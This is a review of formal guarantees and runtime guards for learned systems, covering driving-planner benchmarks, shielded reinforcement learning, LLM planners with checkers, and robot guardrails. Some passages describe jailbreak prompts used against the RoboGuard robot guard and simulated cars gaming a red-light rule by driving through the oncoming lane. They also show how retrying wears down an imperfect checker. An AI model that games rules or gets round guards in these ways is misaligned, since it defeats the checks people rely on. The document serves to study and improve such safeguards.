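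Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this gives 99.64% for an hour, so the failure rate could be as high as about 0.4% per hour. That would be unacceptable in a lift, and even more so in an aircraft. To guarantee a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the model would have to be wrong fewer than about three times in ten trillion steps.

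### Can anyone write down the rules for harm?

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the risks that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of a Mars mission's failure risk, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

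Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading research team simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The starting state of a real body would also be hard to measure.

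Some kinds of harm are hard to define as well as to predict. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so no rule about the photograph alone can classify it as misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that a capable system may satisfy a measurable substitute for "harm" in ways nobody wanted. They hope to learn specifications from human behaviour or write them with AI's help, but admit that both approaches need much more work.

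In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spend the time listing specific threats and dealing with them directly.

One of the proposal's co-authors replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it never excludes something that can really happen. For example, it can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. RSS similarly assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake, without predicting when its driver will brake.

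This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but a guard whose model covers everything that could happen may allow almost no useful actions. If the limits on a person's behaviour are wide enough to include everything people do, a household robot may have to stay still whenever someone is in the room. Caution restricts the system more as its surroundings become less predictable.

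The reply also argues that absolute proof and mere estimates are not the only options. A verifier could show, for example, that the probability of overheating is at most 1%. A monitor could compare the world model with incoming observations and switch to a backup when they disagree. The guarantee could also cover only a short period. In a version called black-box Simplex, the computer accepts the advanced controller's next command only if the backup could still recover afterwards, so it needs to verify only a few steps at a time. These methods are sound for machines that have a safe fallback, but they offer less protection against harm that appears months later, such as the misuse of a chemical recipe.

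Each side's argument holds for some properties. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrow guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make certain listed pathogens, or that a computer chip works only in a permitted area. Engineers can specify these properties, and Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies doesn't apply to them. The argument does apply to a general guarantee that an AI system will cause no harm, which nobody has shown how to specify.

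### Where the proposal stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far has been Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", a guard that lets an output through only if it comes with a proof.

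The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

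The programme's first application is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall. This is an easier problem than household robots or medical advice because a firewall handles digital messages with exact formats, so its designers can describe most of what matters to its correctness. An earlier DARPA project also showed that verified software can resist attackers. Success with a firewall would therefore be little evidence of whether anyone can model a city street.

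Ammann expects AI agents to write more and more of the proofs, while people check the specifications and assumptions behind them. Having AI write the proofs would remove one of the main burdens of formal verification, but people would still have to get the specifications right.

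## Simulation experiments in driving and control

A proof can show that a guard enforces its rules, but not whether the guarded machine performs better than the alternatives. Researchers study that question mostly in simulation, where they can test several controllers in identical situations. The largest public tests are in driving, and the ranking of rule-based and learned systems on them has changed considerably since 2023.

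### The nuPlan benchmark

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose the car's path and speed. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and a test set called Val14, which has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. Each planner receives a detailed map and the position and speed of everything around the car, so it does not have to interpret camera images.

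In the non-reactive version of the test, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive version, the other vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic ahead of them. The planner earns up to 100 points in each scenario for progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. If it causes a collision with another vehicle, it usually scores zero for that scenario.

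The simplest competitor was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than 20 years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* a safety margin. With the usual exponent, δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the safety margin accelerates at 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the margin, the car starts to brake gently. This formula scored 76 in non-reactive traffic and 77 in reactive traffic. The best of the learned planners that Dauner and colleagues took from earlier work scored 73 and 72.

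They then built a better rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each candidate, assuming that everyone else moves at constant velocity, and picks the best. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92. Some of that lead may come from its selection formula, which closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring.

A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the win is weak evidence for hybrids. The network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulator steers the car using only the first two seconds. The hybrid therefore drove exactly as the rule-based planner did. The network raised a separate score for predicting the human driver's path from 42 to 84, which also counted in the challenge. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path,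 the reactive driving score fell from 92 to 58.

### Learned planners catch up

Planners that learn by imitating human drivers still gain a lot from rules. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists one such planner, FlowDrive, with a score of 85.4 in reactive traffic on its own and 93.0 with extra guidance and rule-based selection of its paths.

Reinforcement learning has closed the gap without such help. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a network mainly for completing its route and ended the attempt after any collision. A version trained with a reward matched to nuPlan's scoring beat the rule-based PDM-Closed in both non-reactive and reactive traffic by making more progress and driving more smoothly. Despite its lower total, PDM-Closed still scored better on avoiding at-fault collisions, by 98.1 to 97.2 in non-reactive traffic and 97.9 to 97.1 in reactive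 traffic.

The next advance came from self-play, in which one network controls all the simulated road users and learns from their experience. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a network this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without recordings of human driving. Their system, Gigaflow, had 15 collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar planner, which the company Applied Intuition reported in July 2026. It has no rule-based planner to fall back on, and its collision score of 99.0 in reactive traffic is better than PDM-Closed's 97.9.

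The table below also gives scores on InterPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios with roadworks, accident sites and pedestrians who step into the road. A dash means the sources give no score.

| Planner | Rules in operation | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules only | 76 | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules only | 92.8 | 92.1 | 42 |
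| FlowDrive | None | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37 |
| FlowDrive with rule-based selection | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | None | 93.9 | 93.1 | – |
| Gigaflow | None | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54 |
| TerraZero | None | – | 94.2 | 71 |

The best results therefore no longer depend on applying rules during operation. In reactive traffic, TerraZero, a purely learned planner, is tied with a hybrid. The hybrid has the highest score in non-reactive traffic, but Wu and colleagues report no score for TerraZero there.

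The InterPlan results appear to clearly favour learning, with some reservations. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, which several InterPlan scenarios require, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that such benchmarks partly reflect the design limits of that one planner. SPDM, a rule-based planner with more candidate paths, scores 64. TerraZero had also trained on computer-generated roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers, so these situations were not especially unusual for it. Wu and colleagues criticise SPDM because it needs different settings to do well on each benchmark, but they also adjust TerraZero's driving-style inputs for each benchmark, without retraining it.

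TerraZero's training still uses rules written by people. The simulator penalises collisions, leaving the road and other violations, and it includes rule-based vehicles and pedestrians. After training, nothing checks that the network follows those rules.

Jaeger and colleagues found that a rule-based planner scored 73 points on CARLA, another driving simulator, while their learned planner scored 64. The rule-based planner receives information no real car would have, including which type of hazard is about to occur, and uses special rules for some hazard types.

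### A guard with a wrong forecast

Mosaic runs two planners side by side, PDM-Closed and the version of FlowDrive with rule-based selection. A guard rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a formula picks the better of the remaining paths. If the guard rejects both paths, the car makes an emergency stop. The combined system caused 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone.

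The guard assumes that all other road users keep moving at constant velocity, which is often wrong because people turn, brake and step off the kerb. Two seconds should otherwise be enough for many hazards, since a car travelling at 15 m/s, about the highest speed in nuPlan, stops in 1.9 seconds at the guard's emergency braking rate of 8 m/s². Many of the remaining 16 collisions therefore probably involved movements that the forecast missed, though simulator faults may have caused some. Even with a proof that the guard prevents all collisions when other road users keep a constant velocity, collisions would still have occurred in about 1.4% of scenarios.

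The improvement from 25 to 16 also had more than one cause. Le Large and colleagues roughly doubled the emergency braking rate, from 4.05 to 8 m/s², and applied the check at all speeds instead of only below 5 m/s.

An inaccurate model is less dangerous when engineers know how large its error can be. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* reports microgrid simulations in which a safety guard had only approximate equations for the microgrids' dynamics. It kept the microgrids safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controllers to make them misbehave. The safety guarantee held in full because the equations' true error stayed within a known limit. For a pedestrian, a limit that covered every possible change of direction would be much wider, and a car that respected it would often have to drive very slowly.

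### Rules fed by a learned camera system

All the nuPlan planners receive nearly perfect information. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested planners without that advantage. He replaced the planner in UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan, with each of 16 textbook methods and left its perception unchanged. He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and inserts other cars. A planner's score, again out of 100, combines how much of the route it completes with how safely and smoothly it drives.

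Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It first searches for a path the car can physically follow around obstacles, then optimises the steering and speed along it. Picking the best of 16 after seeing the results somewhat overstates its advantage, but a closely related planner reached 41.0, and Look did not tune any of them on HUGSIM.

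The largest gain came when another car stood still in or near the route. UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. Ordinary rules for avoiding obstacles clearly helped, but hitting a stationary car in 16% of scenarios is far from safe. The textbook planners brought no gain against cars that steered at the simulated vehicle. Most of them also covered less of the route than UniAD's planner because they drove more slowly.

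Learned systems have also improved on this benchmark. A newer one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a score of 56 for a self-play planner, which is still far from solving the benchmark even though the planner receives exact positions instead of camera images. That score may come from a different version of the simulator.

Rules can also correct a learned plan before the car follows it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that does this, partly by checking whether the planned path would overlap with another object. Over 220 simulated routes, the layer reduced collisions by a learned planner called VAD from 117 to 97, and from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. The routes must be full of hazards for any planner to crash that often, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary roads.

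Removing parts of the layer, one at a time, on 36 of those routes gives a measure of the price of caution:

| Version | Collisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 10 | 22 |
| Without the overlap check | 17 | 20 |
| Without the reward for making progress | 2 | 15 |

The last version prevents most collisions and would be the best choice if only collisions mattered, but with it the car fails to reach its destination on 21 of the 36 routes.

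### Learning with and without a shield

A shield with a correct model of the environment prevents every violation of its rule, but it could also affect performance. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they also learned better. One likely reason is that shielded agents spend less of their training on attempts that end in failure. The researchers say the method's main downside is that someone must first build an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

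*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes that work for small grid worlds, where an agent must avoid lava on slippery ground or escape from a pursuer. The software generates the shield's model directly from the simulated world. This makes shielding much more convenient for research, but the model then matches the world exactly, which a model of a physical machine never does.

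In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents learned to control three simulated machines while sending as few commands as possible. A guard could override an agent's commands and penalised the agent for each override. The researchers then disabled both the override and the penalty.

| Machine | Average time between commands with the guard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
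| Four-rotor drone | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Longer times are better here because the aim was to communicate less. Control was also worse without the guard, as one measure of how far the machine strayed from its target rose from 2.95 to 5.81 for the cart and from 2.33 to 6.99 for the drone. In these tasks the guard improved both safety and performance.

### Do agents come to depend on the guard?

An agent can also learn unsafe behavior when a shield corrects its actions during training. Suppose an agent learning to fill a water tank opens the valve when the tank is nearly full, and the shield closes it each time. The tank never overflows and the agent still collects its reward, so training does not discourage it from opening the valve. Without the shield, the same agent would let the tank overflow.

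Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They repeated each combination of settings with 10 random seeds because a single training run can go well by chance. A run time assurance guard can be active during training, afterwards or both, and an agent's results under one arrangement do not show how it would behave under another.

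*Learning When to Act* tested a variant in which the time between commands was fixed and the agent learned only the commands. On the pendulum, the guard then intervened in 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional hand-designed controller. Its good behaviour came mostly from the guard. The paper also ran a comparison with the guard disabled, but it changed the training as well, so the comparison can't show whether the other agents depended on the guard. A direct test would train an agent with the guard and then switch the guard off.

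An agent's dependence on its guard matters even if nobody intends to remove the guard. If training under a guard makes an agent issue 100 times as many dangerous commands, the fraction the guard misses has to be 100 times smaller to keep the system equally safe. A sensor fault that stops the guard from detecting hazards would also be more dangerous, because the agent would be more likely to need correcting at that moment.

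### What simulated driving leaves out

Simulation is good at identifying causes. In Look's experiment, UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception system, so a better planner could have avoided those crashes without better cameras. Nobody could establish this from road records, because no two cars meet exactly the same traffic.

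Simulation is much weaker evidence about how often a system will fail in use. Val14's scenarios total only 4.7 hours of driving. If a planner completed them all without a collision, the rule of three would put its collision rate below about 0.64 per hour, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply to ordinary driving only if the scenarios were a fair sample of it, but Dauner and colleagues selected them by type, taking up to 100 from each of 14 types.

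Longer simulations are easy to run, so the number of hours is not the main obstacle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran Gigaflow for an average of 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. That is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour, within the range that IEC 61508 sets for SIL 1. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. But the other vehicles in this test were copies of the same network, all set to prioritise safety, whereas some real drivers are drunk, distracted or lost, and some run red lights.

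nuPlan also does not penalise running a red light, so a planner could do it repeatedly and still score well. The simulated traffic is unrealistic too. If a planner drives faster than the recorded human did, objects can appear suddenly in front of it. Vehicles in non-reactive traffic ignore the planner's car, and those in reactive traffic keep so strictly to the centre of their lanes that Dauner and colleagues call them unrealistically passive. Replaying the human driver's route scores only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points less than PDM-Closed, partly because a recording can't respond when the other cars behave differently. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested planners with a different simulation of reactive traffic, and the learned ones did clearly better, so some of the rule-based planners' early lead may have come from the simulator.

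As planners improve, these faults account for more of the remaining failures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 of Gigaflow's nuPlan collisions and blamed none on their planner. They attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise in the recordings, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. Developers have an interest in clearing their own planner, but if these findings are right, a higher nuPlan score would no longer be much evidence of greater safety.

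A network can also learn to exploit flaws in its simulator. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers discovered this by watching recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA, a second simulator, where about 16% were of this kind. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators differ on when a car counts as having entered the junction. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two networks scored about 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93, although one of them collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

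In early experiments, the Tartu cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. The networks also made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included small random errors in steering and acceleration. Moving to a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics was enough to cause this second problem.

Most of these experiments leave out the perception errors that occur in a real car. HUGSIM comes closest to including them, but its images are reconstructions, and a network may misread them in different places than it would real images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody should make claims about self-play planners in the physical world until researchers have transferred them there, and that their own system would need a much more realistic model of sensing before that transfer.

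## Experiments on language models combined with rules and solvers

A language model outputs text, such as a plan, a program or an answer, which ordinary software can often check before anyone acts on it. Several groups have compared a language model on its own with the same model combined with a checker or a solver.

### Language models against classical planners

A planning task has a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions. In Blocksworld, the goal is a particular arrangement of stacked blocks, and the planner may move one block at a time. Classical planners are rule-based programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Because the rules are exact, another program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out step by step.

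*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of such tasks for language models, and GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld tests. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of 600 tasks with three to five blocks, but only 23.63% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps. The classical planner Fast Downward solved 100% of both sets. It took about 0.12 seconds per small task, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

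In another test, o1-preview received 100 tasks with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54, none of which could work.

In March 2026 Carchidi used these results to argue that learned models improve without becoming dependable, whereas symbolic planners are accurate on problems of any size. By then the results came from an old model. Carchidi also wrongly describes one of the tests, on which o1-preview scored 52.8%, as a version with incomplete knowledge. That test contains the same information as the original and changes only the names of the blocks and actions.

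In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a much harder comparison, which they have since updated with a 2026 model. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second round, they replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

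| Planner | Type | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

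The best language model therefore solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner, and almost as many as the planner when the names were random. Memory may partly explain this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with meaningful ones.

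The ranking also depends on the kind of task. In Blocksworld, where o1-preview had done badly on long problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. On planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

These figures weaken Carchidi's case in two ways. Language models can now plan about as well as specialised programs, and the specialised programs failed on more than a third of the tasks. A classical planner guarantees soundness, meaning that any plan it returns obeys the rules, but it returns nothing when it runs out of time. A language model may return a plan that contains an illegal step, with nothing in the plan to mark that step as wrong. Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that a separate checking program had accepted, so the score of 245 is for a model combined with a checker.

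The other advantage of classical planners is that they often need only seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language models run on clusters of specialised chips and use orders of magnitude more energy. This matters on a drone, which has little power to spare and may lose its radio link to a data centre.

### The generate-and-check loop

If plans are easy to check, a language model can try again whenever it gets one wrong. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) bases a design on this idea. The model proposes a plan, and programs called critics test it. If a critic finds a fault, such as a drone route that crosses a forbidden zone between the third and fourth waypoints, the system reports the fault to the model and requests a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes every critic or the system stops without one.

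According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), soundness comes from the critics, because the system outputs only plans that pass them. Completeness, which means finding a plan whenever one exists, depends on the model, because the critics can only choose among the plans it generates. If the critics are sound, a better model therefore makes the system more useful but not safer.

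The measured gains can be large. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reached 97% inside such a loop on a test of finding meeting times that suit everyone. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 94% on its own. With sound critics, the remaining 3% are cases where the loop found no answer, which is usually safer than giving a wrong one.

If a model has a 0.24 probability of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. If the model fails for the same reason every time, ten attempts are no better than one, although feedback from the critics may help it overcome the problem.

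Retrying is dangerous when the critic makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the critic accepts every right plan but also lets through a fraction ε of the wrong ones. The share of accepted plans that are wrong is then

(1 − p)ε ÷ [p + (1 − p)ε]

The loop runs until the critic accepts a plan, whether or not the plan is correct. If the critic accepts 1% of wrong plans (ε = 1%), the loop ends with a wrong plan in about 0.1% of cases when the model is right 90% of the time, and in 8.3% of cases when the model is right 10% of the time. If the task is impossible, every accepted plan is wrong, and the chance that the critic has accepted one after 100 attempts is 63%.

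This is a strong reason not to use another language model as the only critic. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for symbolic checkers, adopts a violation limit of less than 1% and says even strong learned judges accept wrong answers too often to meet it.

### Guards for robots and software agents

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the current surroundings of a robot that takes orders in ordinary language. Its designers give it three general rules: respect privacy, hurt nobody and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model that is not given the user's request uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific rules in temporal logic, such as "never go to region 2". A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules and replaces the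 plan if it breaks any of them.

The main test used hostile prompts written to make the robot's language model produce unsafe plans. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of attempts that ended in an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the share was 5.2%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks, though there were only ten. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. By the rule of three, 35 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, so this test doesn't show that RoboGuard works better on a real robot than in simulation.

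In the formula for a guarded system, the share of dangerous commands missed would be 2.3 ÷ 92.3, or about one in 40. IEC 61508 associates a risk reduction of this size with SIL 1. The reduction is useful, but it would not be enough for a robot that could kill someone whenever the guard failed.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional program always returns a plan that satisfies the specific rules. The failures came from the language model that writes those rules. In some tests, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. When it did not write out its reasoning first, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

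Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested AgentSpec, a language in which people write rules, on simulated household robots, software that runs code, and self-driving cars. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when a robot is about to pour a liquid, and it stops the robot if the object underneath is not on a list of things that may get wet. The list includes a houseplant but not a laptop. This rule covers 96 of the 250 dangerous household tasks in the test.

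| | RoboGuard, hostile prompts in simulation | AgentSpec, simulated household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks carried out, no guard | 92.3% | 0% to 78.57%, depending on the hazard |
| Dangerous tasks carried out, with guard | 2.3% | 0% for all ten hazards |
| Safe tasks completed, no guard | 100% | 58.62% |
| Safe tasks completed, with guard | 100% | 54.26% |
| Delay | One extra call to a language model | About a millisecond per check |

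The robot with AgentSpec failed at about one in 13 of the safe tasks that it would otherwise have completed. The delay AgentSpec adds is negligible compared with the 9.82 seconds that an average household task took.

Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the 0% result shows that a few short rules can express those hazards and that the software enforces them. It gives no estimate of how often a robot would meet a hazard that nobody had listed. The robot also receives the laptop's identity from the simulator, whereas a real robot would depend on its camera to recognise it.

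Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Those rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, the o1-written rules had a reported recall of 70.96%, meaning they missed about 29% of the dangerous actions.

The mistakes in the generated rules resemble those that people make in specifications, and AgentSpec would enforce them exactly as written. One rule banned pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. A rule about where to put a lit candle did not check whether the robot was holding one. A rule for driving in fog or rain limited speed only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the rule written by people had it adjust its following distance.

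### Turning a written policy into logic

Organisations have many rules written in ordinary language. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that translates these rules into logic and then tests a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works, using the admission policy of an imaginary park as an example.

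Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off, and anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in units of five, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to enter in the low season, and it answers no.

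The chatbot's answer is wrong because a visitor who buys 15 credits for $9 can stay under the limit. With the smaller discount, the price is $28.13, and the $10 fee raises it to $38.13. The credits cover $15 of this, and the visitor pays the other $23.13 in cash. Including the $9 for the credits, the visitor has spent $32.13, and tax brings the total to $35.34, six cents under the limit. The obvious calculation leaves out the credits and seems to support the chatbot. The larger discount lowers the low-season price from $37.50 to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50 and tax makes it $35.75, which is over the limit. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

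To check such an answer, a language model first turns each sentence of the policy into a formula with named variables, such as

isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

This happens once, and people can review the result. When an answer arrives, three language models separately translate it into premises P ("senior, low season, $35.40") and a conclusion C ("cannot enter"). If they disagree about the meaning, the service declines to approve the answer. Otherwise a solver takes the policy's formulas M and asks what follows:

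- If M and P together imply C, the answer is valid.
- If M and P together imply that C is false, the answer is invalid.
- If they imply neither, the solver produces one case where C holds and one where it fails.

For the senior at the park, the third outcome applies, and the case in which C fails is the one with 15 credits.

### Which accuracy figure matters

An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness for the service, using their own definition: one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. Because this counts decisions where the service approved nothing, a service that never approved any answer would score 100%. They say that customers care about how often a request ends in a wrong approval, which is a reasonable concern for a company running a chatbot. But someone about to act on an approved answer needs to know the share of approved answers that are right.

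The test had 563 questions with answers. Each method judged every answer three times, making 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about incorrect ones.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges that agree, no solver | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
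| One language-model judge with extended reasoning, no solver | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

Even in the strictest version of the service, about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. The language model judging alone, with extended reasoning, approved more than three times as many correct answers, and 92.7% of its approvals were right, compared with 94.4% for the service. That gap is too small to establish a difference on this number of cases, particularly as each case appears three times. On this test, adding the solver mostly made the system approve fewer answers.

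The errors enter when a model translates the policy or the answer, and the solver is very unlikely to have caused them. In an airline's refund policy, one sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section grants refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The model translated both as rules without exceptions, so the formal policy contradicted itself for anyone denied boarding on a flight that operated. The policy also offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, so no translation of that sentence can be right until the airline decides what it means.

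Requiring three translations to agree removes only some of these errors. One translation led to 27 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions (1.6%), and 10 remained when all three had to agree. If the translations failed independently at the 1.6% rate, all three would almost never fail on the same answer. They all use the same formal policy, and the models probably mistranslate some sentences in the same way, so this looks like another common-cause failure.

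Human review of the formal policy seems to help a great deal. For the airline policy, several hours of review raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test was small, and about two-thirds of its cases may have influenced the review. Still, the result suggests that people should spend their time on the rules, which they can check once and reuse.

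The paper's best evidence for using a solver comes from a test in which a chatbot revised rejected answers and resubmitted them up to ten times. The test included 14 questions that the source documents do not answer, so any approval was an error. Amazon's solver-based service eventually approved an answer to one of them, a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. Such errors are expected with retrying, because each resubmission is another chance for a wrong answer to be approved.

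A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. That is acceptable for reviewing a mission plan, but a car at 20 m/s travels 100 to 300 metres in that time.

### Finding the ambiguity before it matters

Other groups have found the same bottleneck. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks contracts against a company's policies. Rewriting vague policies as explicit conditions raised a language model's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% without a logic engine, whereas asking the model to reason in a more structured way barely helped. Adding the logic engine improved consistency, and 97.0% of the full system's decisions stayed the same across ten runs.

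Disagreement between translations can also be a sign that a requirement is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to medical devices. Its software translates each requirement several times and uses a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. For example, one translation of "sound the alarm if pressure is high for five seconds" might require five seconds without a break, and another five seconds in total. The solver can then find a sequence of readings on which the two differ, and an engineer can decide which one the requirement should mean. Because many accidents start with a wrong specification, this may be a better use of language models than having them write the final rules unsupervised.

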